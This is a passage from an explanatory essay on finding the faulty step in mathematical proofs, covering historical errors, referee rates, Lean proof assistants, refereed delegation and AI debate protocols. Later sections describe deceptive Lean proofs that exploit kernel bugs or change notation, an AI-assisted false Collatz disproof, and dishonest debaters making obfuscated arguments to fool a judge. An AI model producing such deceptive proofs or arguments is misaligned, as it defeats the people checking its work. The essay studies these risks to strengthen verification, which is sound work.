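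Other mathematicians had been more willing to accept Simpson's result. A French paper, *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012), supported it by showing that, for spaces in which every loop can be shrunk to a point, approximate inverses allow nothing that exact ones don't. This answered the doubt about the refutation but didn't locate the fault either.

Finding the fault required better knowledge of the diagrams. Henry (2017), in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category*, pointed out that the 1991 paper does not allow loops of arrows in its pasting schemes, but that gluing two permitted diagrams together can create one. The proof of Lemma 3.4 seems to assume that the result is always permitted. Henry considered this a probable source of the failure but still called the location of the mistake unclear. *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) attributes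 the error to Kapranov and Voevodsky underestimating how complicated pasting diagrams can be and setting aside "subtleties" that were essential.

The first half of the refuted paper claims that certain collections of diagrams can describe all spaces, and the second half claims that these collections are equivalent to strict groupoids. Simpson's refutation left open which half was wrong. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, proved a version of the first claim with a better-behaved class of diagrams, which suggested that the error was in the second half. The result showed that the idea behind the first half was sound, though not that its original proof was.

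In the second half, Hadzihasanovic picked out one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. It begins with "Therefore" and claims that if two diagrams represent the same thing in the strict algebra, a series of elementary changes will turn one into the other. The counterexample is the two ways of sliding a past b, which become the same identity in the strict algebra but can't be deformed into each other on the sphere. Simpson had used this phenomenon in 1998, so running the original counterexample through the proof did eventually reveal the faulty step. This took 22 years because somebody had to translate the counterexample into the paper's language of diagrams. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025), which Hadzihasanovic co-wrote, credits both Henry and Hadzihasanovic with pinpointing specific mistakes.

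### A flawed proof of a true theorem

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, so nobody could have found a counterexample to it.

Kempe removed one region with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and tried to put the region back. The difficult case is a region whose five neighbours are coloured, in order around it, blue, red, blue, yellow and green. Kempe wanted to recolour both blue neighbours. He used chains, where a chain is all the regions that can be reached from a starting region by passing only through regions of two chosen colours. Swapping the two colours throughout a chain never gives neighbouring regions the same colour.

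If the red neighbour's red–yellow chain does not reach the yellow neighbour, swapping the colours on that chain makes red available. The same is true of its red–green chain and the green neighbour. If both chains do reach, the red–green chain separates the first blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap the first blue neighbour's blue–yellow chain and turn that neighbour yellow. The red–yellow chain separates the second blue neighbour from the green one, so we can swap the second blue neighbour's blue–green chain and turn that neighbour green. Blue is then available for the missing region.

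Each swap is legitimate by itself, but the two fences can cross at a red region. The first swap may then turn part of the red–yellow fence blue, and the second swap relies on that fence. Heawood drew a map on which making both swaps gives two neighbouring regions the same colour. The map can easily be coloured with four colours in another way, so in Lakatos's terms it is a local counterexample, not a global one.

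Kempe's proof stood for eleven years partly because no one had a reason to doubt its conclusion. Without a refutation of that conclusion, there was no false line to trace back from and no conflict set, so someone had to doubt a particular step and build an example that broke it. Heawood also found that the sound part of Kempe's argument proves that five colours are enough.

### How much referees check

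Journals normally ask one or more mathematicians to referee a proof before publishing it, but some errors remain. The most quoted figure for how many comes from Lamport, who went through 51 reviews that George Bergman, a careful reader, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport reports that 17 of the 51 reviewed papers contained an error, which he defined as any false statement in a result or its proof that the author had taken to be true. In *Making Math More Rigorous*, Lamport (2022) goes further and says there is evidence that about a third of published, refereed papers contain significant errors.

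The figure shows that a careful reader can find mistakes in a good many papers that have already passed refereeing, but the sample doesn't support a claim about mathematics as a whole. Even if the 51 papers had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 22% to 47%. They were papers that one person reviewed in his own areas, and Lamport judged what counted as an error. An incorrect statement may be easy to repair. But Bergman may have missed some errors, so the real rate could be higher.

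Referees don't usually check every line. Line Edslev Andersen's *On the Nature and Role of Peer Review in Mathematics* (2017), which draws on interviews with mathematicians, describes referees who concentrate on the parts that seem doubtful and judge much of the rest by whether it fits what they know. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it will miss faults in steps that look routine.

Voevodsky (2014) recounts in *Univalent Foundations* that groups of mathematicians had studied his paper "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers" in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work. He did not discover until 1999 or 2000 that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He was lecturing on the material at the time, and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but a weaker one was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky thought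 the error had gone unnoticed because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. The experience frightened him, and he began looking for software that could check proofs.

An unknown author with a spectacular result may get a closer reading. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then an adjunct professor few specialists had heard of, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, mathematicians visiting the Institute refereed it and the journal accepted it in three weeks, which is unusually fast. Length can keep even determined referees from checking a whole proof. A panel of twelve spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way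 to pack spheres and relies on extensive computer calculations. They reported being 99% certain that the proof was correct, but could not check all the calculations.

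## What proof assistants locate and what they leave open

Hales wasn't satisfied with the referees' 99% certainty, so in 2003 he began Flyspeck, a project to have computers check the whole proof. Flyspeck, which finished in 2014, used proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to translate the argument into that language and judge whether the translation is faithful.

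### The kernel

*50 years of proof assistants* traces the usual design to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system. Its programming language had a data type for theorems, and the only way to create a theorem was to apply a rule of inference to axioms or existing theorems. The small part of the program that enforces this is called the kernel. A mistake anywhere else in the program may stop someone from proving a true statement, but it shouldn't let them prove a false one.

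Lean, which appeared in 2013, is now the best-known proof assistant among mathematicians. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote it.

Line 5 of Freed's proof that 1 = 2 would not compile in Lean. Lean's library has a rule for cancelling z from xz = yz, but using it requires a proof that z is not 0. In line 5, z is b − a, which is 0 by line 1, so no such proof exists. Lines 6 to 8 would compile if line 5 were assumed.

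A line that fails to compile may still be correct. The author may have skipped a detail that any mathematician could fill in, or the library may lack a standard lemma. When people first type an informal proof into Lean, most of its lines fail for reasons like these, so the real fault is hard to pick out. Formalizing the outline first makes it easier to find.

### Formalizing a suspect proof

Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. With it, a checker can go through a suspect argument as follows:

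1. State the theorem and its lemmas in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof.
2. Prove the theorem from the lemmas.
3. Try to prove each lemma, and also look for a counterexample to it.
4. If a lemma resists both, split it into smaller lemmas and repeat.

Take the careless proof that √4 is irrational, whose author assumed that √4 = p/q in lowest terms and inferred that p is a multiple of 4 because p² is. Writing p as 4r in p² = 4q² then gives q² = 4r², so by the same reasoning q is a multiple of 4, and p and q have a common factor after all. In Lean, the outline looks like this:

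```lean
theorem A (p q : Nat) (h : p^2 = 4 * q^2) : 4 ∣ p^2 := sorry
theorem B (n : Nat) (h : 4 ∣ n^2) : 4 ∣ n := sorry
theorem C (p q : Nat) (h : p^2 = 4 * q^2) (hp : 4 ∣ p) : 4 ∣ q^2 := sorry

theorem sqrt4 (p q : Nat) (h : p^2 = 4 * q^2) : ¬ Nat.Coprime p q :=
  Nat.not_coprime_of_dvd_of_dvd (by decide)
    (B p (A p q h)) (B q (C p q h (B p (A p q h))))
```

The bar ∣ means "divides", and the last theorem states that p and q have a common factor. Its proof uses only the three lemmas and a library result, so once it compiles, the kernel has confirmed that the lemmas imply the theorem. The theorem is false for p = 2 and q = 1, so {A, B, C} is a conflict set. A and C can be proved with a line or two of algebra. B is false for n = 2, since 4 divides 2² but not 2.

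Lemma B can be tested directly because it doesn't mention √4 or the assumption that the author hoped to contradict, so it avoids the problem bisection has with proofs by contradiction. But whoever formalizes a lemma may state it more broadly than the author needed. If the author had applied B only to odd numbers, n = 2 would be irrelevant. The checker should confirm that the counterexample fits everything the author had assumed by that point, as it does here, where the author applies B with n = p.

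Cauchy's proof about continuous sums would fail earlier, at the second stage. To write his steps 2 and 3 in Lean, someone has to state whether n may depend on α. The proof of step 4 would then stall, and Lean would display the claim still to be proved. Seidel had to search for the gap by hand.

Each gap is a separate task, so strangers can share the work. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a manager who sets a project's architecture while others "fill the holes". AI systems now fill many of these gaps. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines.

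Proving or refuting a hard lemma in Lean is at least as hard as doing it on paper, so the search for the faulty step may end at a gap that nobody can fill. An argument that rests on human judgement can't be put into Lean.

### Gaps in published proofs

Formalization has exposed gaps in proofs that mathematicians had accepted. In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing some algebra that Norbert Roby had published in 1965, on which a large theory called crystalline cohomology depends. They couldn't get one of Roby's arguments through Lean, and it turned out to be wrong. The result still held because a later book contained a different proof. Using another proof assistant, Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur on the geometry of hyperbolic spaces while formalizing it. Gouëzel and Shchur published a corrected proof of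 the theorem in 2019.

Flyspeck also ended by confirming its theorem. In 2010, partway through the project, Hales and five colleagues published a revision of the original proof with a list of errata. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Scholze suspected that few people had read the details. Johan Commelin and others finished the formal proof in 2022. They found no serious error and replaced one of the heavier tools in the argument with a simpler one.

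In all four cases the theorem survived, so none of these people had a counterexample to work from. Formalization is especially useful without a counterexample, because it forces someone to look at the routine steps that referees tend to skip. Kapranov and Voevodsky wrote "Obvious" as the proof of a proposition, where a Lean user would have had to write `sorry`, which marks a missing proof.

### When Lean accepts an absurd theorem

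Lean sometimes accepts a theorem that looks false, such as the claim that some natural number x satisfies x − 1 = x. The fault could be in the formal statement, the definitions behind it, an added axiom, the software around the kernel or the kernel itself. It makes sense to check them in that order. Each theorem needs a new statement, but every Lean user relies on the same kernel, so mistakes in the kernel are much rarer.

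This happens because Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers to stop at 0, so 0 − 1 is 0 and x = 0 satisfies the equation. Another common mistake is to give a theorem contradictory assumptions, so that it holds only because there are no cases to which it applies. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement. An audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, empty theorems and unreliable axioms, according to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

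The same article describes a dispute of this kind over Alain Connes's conjecture that if a group satisfies two conditions, a certain algebra built from the group determines it completely. In August 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample, two different groups with the same algebra, along with 37,000 lines of Lean code. The next day J. L. Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, argued that one of the groups satisfies neither condition. Nielsen suggested three explanations: the code may define a condition differently from Connes's sources, the proof may cover only part of the group, or the group in the code may differ from the one in OpenAI's written description.

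Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compile. If the kernel is sound, the two sides can't both have proved their claims about the same objects under the same definitions. Someone has to compare the definitions line by line to find out which side has the intended group, because running the kernel again won't show that. It could be OpenAI.

### Axioms and surrounding software

Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted, even if a lemma the proof relies on still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the `sorry` because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An ordinary proof should use at most three standard axioms.

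Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what the command can catch. While testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6, the security firm found a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string. For a piece starting at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Lean lets users prove things by running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom list showed an extra entry for the compiled calculation.

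A deliberately deceptive proof requires stronger precautions. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and these can insert unchecked theorems or change the notation so that a statement no longer means what a reader would expect. For proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-written ones, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that its statement and all the definitions it uses match those in that file, and can check the proof with several independently written kernels.

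### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it, N, by 3N + 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independent kernel, nanoda, accepted it.

Nobody could dismiss the result on sight, since some enormous number might never reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof, which showed that the fault was in the kernel. According to extracts from the developers' account, posted by skybrian as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one argument in a complicated kind of definition. Lean's ordinary input route does check that argument, so the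 bug could be reached only by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix an hour after the report.

Nanoda did check that argument, but it had an unrelated bug, which someone had reported and fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar had tested with a slightly older version that still had the bug. The proof used an expression that the other kernel never inspected and nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

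Two kernels with independent bugs should rarely both fail on a proof written in good faith, but independence gives less protection against an author who is looking for bugs in both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. The two failures had a shared cause, as when an author and a checker misread the same definition.

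Researchers have found other kernel bugs by looking for them. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one that was fixed a few days before the Collatz episode. It didn't affect people who used comparator. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports another, found during an attempt to prove parts of the kernel correct. Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* These bugs are a reason to check a surprising result with several up-to-date kernels. The recent ones took deliberate effort to exploit, so they give little reason to doubt an ordinary Lean proof.

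### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

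A day later OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The kernel catches a sign error if someone has formalized the line that contains it. If the three manuscripts had come with complete formal proofs of their theorems, OpenAI could have corrected the text and kept the results. The withdrawals suggest that the manuscripts didn't have such proofs.

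OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a statement. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the collection. The share with errors is probably higher, because few people had had time to read the manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to come to light.

Even a manuscript with Lean code can contain a faulty step, because the code may prove the theorem by a different route. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of ten results, says that people and the model prepared the manuscripts and the model then formalized each argument. That order makes it more likely that the code follows the text, but the kernel checks only the code. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* confirmed that the ten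 main files contained no `sorry` and no added axioms. It left human readers to judge whether the statements were faithful, including the disputed one about Connes's conjecture.

Those readers also need text they can follow. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's October manuscripts, which they said could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations.

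## Letting two rival solvers narrow their disagreement to one step

Most long arguments and calculations have no formal proof, and the person checking them may be unable to test any of the intermediate claims. But if two solvers carry out the same calculation and get different results, the checker can compare their intermediate results and trace the disagreement back to a faulty step, without knowing which results are right.

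Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this as a way to check the work of rented computers in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), and developed it further in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends the same program to several servers that it doesn't trust. If their results differ, the client acts as referee. The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest, meaning that it runs the program as instructed and reports what it gets. Their prototype, Quin, worked with Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

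### Halving the disagreement

Each step of a running program turns one state, meaning everything in the computer's memory and registers, into the next. If two servers start in the same state and finish in different ones, there must be at least one step before which their states match and after which they differ. The referee finds such a step by bisection, asking both servers for their state at each midpoint. If the two states match, the search moves to the second half, and if they differ, to the first half. When only one step is left, the referee runs it.

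Suppose the program starts with 1 and eight times multiplies by 3 and adds 1. Server A reports 9,841 and server B reports 9,751.

| Point compared | Server A | Server B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| After step 8 | 9,841 | 9,751 | No |
| After step 4 | 121 | 121 | Yes |
| After step 6 | 1,093 | 1,083 | No |
| After step 5 | 364 | 364 | Yes |

Both servers started step 6 with the value 364. The referee works out that 3 × 364 + 1 is 1,093, so server B is wrong. A program of about a trillion steps (2⁴⁰) would need 40 rounds, and the referee would still run only one step.

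A single checker who bisects an argument needs a way to test whether each midpoint is correct. The referee here has no such test, so it doesn't know whether 121 is correct. But if one server is honest, all its states are correct, so the other server's state is correct exactly when the two match. Comparing the states therefore sends the search into the same half of the program as a truth test would. The referee learns which server is honest only at the end, from a single local check.

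This method also works when the reasoning branches. Each state contains every earlier result that the program may still need, so the states form a chain even if the reasoning does not. In the calendar argument, halving the list of claims could lead to a sound step, because some true claims came after the false one. If two solvers had each kept a running list of all their claims, the lists would have differed from step 3 onwards, and halving would have led to step 3.

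### Hashes as commitments

A state can take up many gigabytes, so the servers instead send its hash, a short string of bits computed from it. With a collision-resistant hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash, so matching hashes mean matching states. A hash is also a commitment, because a server that has sent one can't later substitute a different state.

The referee needs only part of the memory to run the disputed step. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the usual solution, a Merkle tree. The server hashes each word of memory, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the whole state. To prove a word's value, the server sends the word along with the neighbouring hash at each level. The referee recomputes the hashes up to the top and checks that the final hash matches the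 one both servers accepted. For a memory of a billion words, the proof contains about 30 hashes. A step normally reads or changes only a few words, so the referee can check it with very little data.

### What the method assumes

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every server is dishonest, the referee can still expose all but one of them, but accepts the last one's wrong result. If the servers all report the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the referee doesn't check it.

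Honest servers must also get results that match to the last bit. This is a problem for machine learning, because computers round decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers could disagree, and the referee would then blame one of them for a rounding difference.

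Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that runs operations in a fixed order. It slowed the training and running of a small Llama language model by around 60% on one type of chip. That overhead is small compared with that of a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself. Their referee first finds the training step where two servers diverge and then the single operation within it. Because there are few checkpoints to compare, the servers send the hashes in one batch, then rerun the disputed stretch with checkpoints closer together. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

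The commitments are binding only as long as nobody can break the hash function. The method also makes a more restrictive assumption, that both sides run the same program. Two mathematicians who reach opposite conclusions usually have different arguments, so they have no shared midpoint to compare.

### Many dishonest challengers

The method's main use so far has been on blockchains, which are public records maintained by many computers that all repeat the same calculations. This repetition makes computing on a blockchain expensive, so systems called optimistic rollups do the calculations elsewhere and post only the results. Anyone can challenge a result within a set period, usually a week on Ethereum, and a program on the blockchain then referees the dispute.

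Since anyone can take part, one attacker can pose as thousands of participants. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum suggested two ways to handle more than two servers. In one, the referee eliminates one dishonest server per round, so 1,000 false claims could delay the result for 1,000 rounds. In the other, an honest server disputes all the false claims at once, which could exhaust its resources.

A knockout tournament would be faster, because most false claims would eliminate one another. With 1,000 claims, it would take ten rounds. But an attacker could eliminate the correct final result by entering it and then losing on purpose with wrong midpoints. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this by making each claim a commitment to the entire run, in the form of a Merkle tree built from the hashes of all its states. Every midpoint must then come with a proof that it belongs to that tree. As a result, nobody can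 misrepresent a correct claim, and any honest participant can defend it, whoever posted it.

The remaining problem was delay, because an attacker may be able to block an honest participant's messages for up to a week in total. If the referee eliminates a claim after a single defeat, every round has to allow for that week. In Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira's *Dave* (2024), the referee eliminates a claim only after it has lost too often for blocked messages to explain the losses. This spreads the allowance over the whole dispute, which should finish in two to five challenge periods for any realistic number of attackers.

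The honest side's costs in Dave grow only with the logarithm of what the attacker loses. For BoLD, a rival system that finishes sooner, Nehab and colleagues cite an estimate that the honest side must have at least 13.4% as much money as the attacker is willing to lose. They designed Dave, so they aren't neutral, but the difference follows from the designs, because in BoLD the honest side has to face all the false claims at once.

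### Debate as a path through a tree of claims

Irving and colleagues' original proposal for AI debate applied a similar idea to questions in ordinary language, where the two sides don't have to run the same program. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements. When asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path down it. If both sides always choose their strongest point, the end of that path shows who was right.

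Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized version, in which the judge is a computer program limited to polynomial time, the same limit that defines P, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. For any problem in PSPACE, some such judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a power of the input's length, however long it takes. It contains P and NP. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

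The proof relies on the fact that any PSPACE problem can be written as a question about whether Alice, moving first, can force a win in a game against Bob. The two take turns, and after the last move the judge only has to do a quick check to see who won. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning move at every turn, and if it is no, Bob always has a winning reply.

For example, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, but there are six. In each round she splits the disputed range in half and states a count for each half, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

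| Disputed range | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. In each round, her two counts must add up to her previous claim, which was wrong, so at least one of them is wrong too. For all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would take 200 rounds, and the judge would only have to do some addition and test one number. But Bob would need to know the true counts. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues mention would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps to find one, which no computer could carry out, so the theorem needs debaters with unlimited computing power.

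*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses a similar halving method to compare two machine learning models, such as models that predict how proteins interact. With two competing solvers, the referee may need only one measurement of the truth, which helps if each measurement is an expensive laboratory experiment. The paper also shows that the solvers may need exponential time in the most demanding version of the task.

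### Cross-examination

When people debated in ordinary language, the dishonest side could often avoid being specific. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from late 2019 in which people argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. When the honest debater attacked a claim, the dishonest one could say they had meant something else.

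Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that knows nothing about what has happened since. The dishonest debater must then either settle every detail of its argument in advance, which leaves the flaw exposed, or make up details as it goes along, and then its copies will contradict one another. Cross-examining a language model is easy because the questioner can leave out the later messages. Human debaters can only approximate this, for example by working in teams of two whose members answer separately.

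Like a hash, cross-examination holds a debater to what it has already said, and it works even when the argument is too long to write down. Bob can ask one copy of Alice about line 7 million and another about line 9 million. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so they can't adjust their answers to agree. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

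### How little the judge has to read

If the argument is short enough to write out, Bob can point to a mistake in it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They consider computations written as circuits of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

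Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. (He can also name the last gate if its output contradicts the answer Alice is defending.) To read the gate's number, the judge needs log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. The judge then reads three more bits, Alice's values for the gate's two inputs and its output. The total is therefore at most

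log₂(size) + 3

bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, which is about a million, this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Suppose Bob names gate 700,001. The judge looks at the circuit diagram and sees that this is an AND gate connected to gates 312 and 540,118. Alice has written 1 and 0 for those two and 1 for gate 700,001. An AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 should give 0, so Bob wins. If the output had been 0, Alice would have won.

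If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can always find a faulty gate to name, for the same reason that a false conclusion requires a faulty step. Because Alice has written everything out, he can find it by checking each gate in turn. The judge then only has to check that gate against its two inputs, without knowing whether the inputs are correct.

No method can do much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. They also show that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only in proportion to log₂(n). Because the theorem allows any constant multiple of log₂(n), their concluding estimate of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem, is too optimistic. If checking the debate took a circuit of about a trillion gates, their method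 would use 43 bits.

Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits only identify the gate to check. A person judging one step of a legal or scientific argument would find the step quickly but might then spend a day evaluating it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a dishonest one might win because refuting its argument would take too long. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that prevent this when the argument can be written out in full. If working out the answer takes T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call these debates "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

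In the simplest version, Alice again writes out the whole argument, Bob names a faulty step, and the judge checks that step. Some steps can be human judgements. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn that leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice predicts what a person would say about each study. A person has to answer only if Bob disputes one of the predictions.

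People don't always agree on whether a study is flawed, so in a more realistic version Alice gives a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of people needn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the result. Even so, if an error in the probabilities changes the chance of each final answer by no more than its own size, the constants in the proof require about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show how few.

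Writing out the whole argument is often the bigger obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, points out that an AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts it learned in training, which people can't judge. If it takes a million such steps, and each would take another million to explain to a person, the full explanation would have a trillion steps. Alice could write only the short version and then expand the one step that Bob disputes, which would take two million steps in all, but Bob would have to choose that step before seeing any of the explanations.

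### What the honest side has to know

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two AI systems will be equally capable and whether one of them will be truthful. They propose methods that need only one solver. One of these works when changing a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the result. The solver proves interactively that it combined the judgements correctly, and the checker verifies a small sample of them. This suits something like a telephone survey, where a few wrong reports don't matter, but not an argument in which one wrong judgement can reverse the conclusion. If one of a million judgements is wrong, a random sample of 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

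Refereed delegation and the forms of debate described here can catch a single fault like this, but only if the honest side can tell where the argument goes wrong. An honest server can do this easily, because it has run the same program and knows the correct state at every point. In the prime example, Bob needs the true count for each half. In the proofs about doubly-efficient debate, he runs the whole computation himself to find Alice's mistake. Barnes and colleagues say a key requirement is that the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of an argument. Under their rules, if the opponent can't show a flaw, the judge assumes that the argument is correct.

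An honest debater can know that the conclusion is false and still lose. In 1998 Carlos Simpson had a correct refutation of Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, but it didn't show which half of their paper was wrong. In a debate that works by halving, someone in his position would have to guess which half contains the error in each round. If an argument has 2²⁰ steps and only one is faulty, a debater who guesses every time has about a one in a million chance of ending up at the faulty step.

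## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and colleagues ran into an early case in late 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. Without friction they must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe has higher pressure and therefore squirts water further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw.

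### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the experiments that followed at OpenAI. Researchers and paid contractors who knew some physics played the debaters. The judges were online workers who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they were attentive but not experts. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, 2020) also advertised for dishonest debaters who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed a dishonest strategy could win. Judges had five minutes for the final round.

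Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein. One is about a train on a circular track, and another is about a ball on a string. In a third, an iceberg floats in each of three baths that are full to the brim. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another contains unfrozen water, and the last contains a railway spike. When the icebergs melt, the water level stays the same in the first two baths and falls in the third.

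On a physics forum, neorich argued that the water level should fall when an iceberg containing an air bubble melts. He or she reasoned that the air has weight, so it makes the iceberg displace a little more water until the ice melts and the air escapes. Each claim sounds right, but the argument leaves out the atmosphere, which pushes up slightly harder on a larger iceberg. If the air in the bubble is as dense as the air outside, this extra push exactly cancels the bubble's weight, so the bubble doesn't make the iceberg displace more water.

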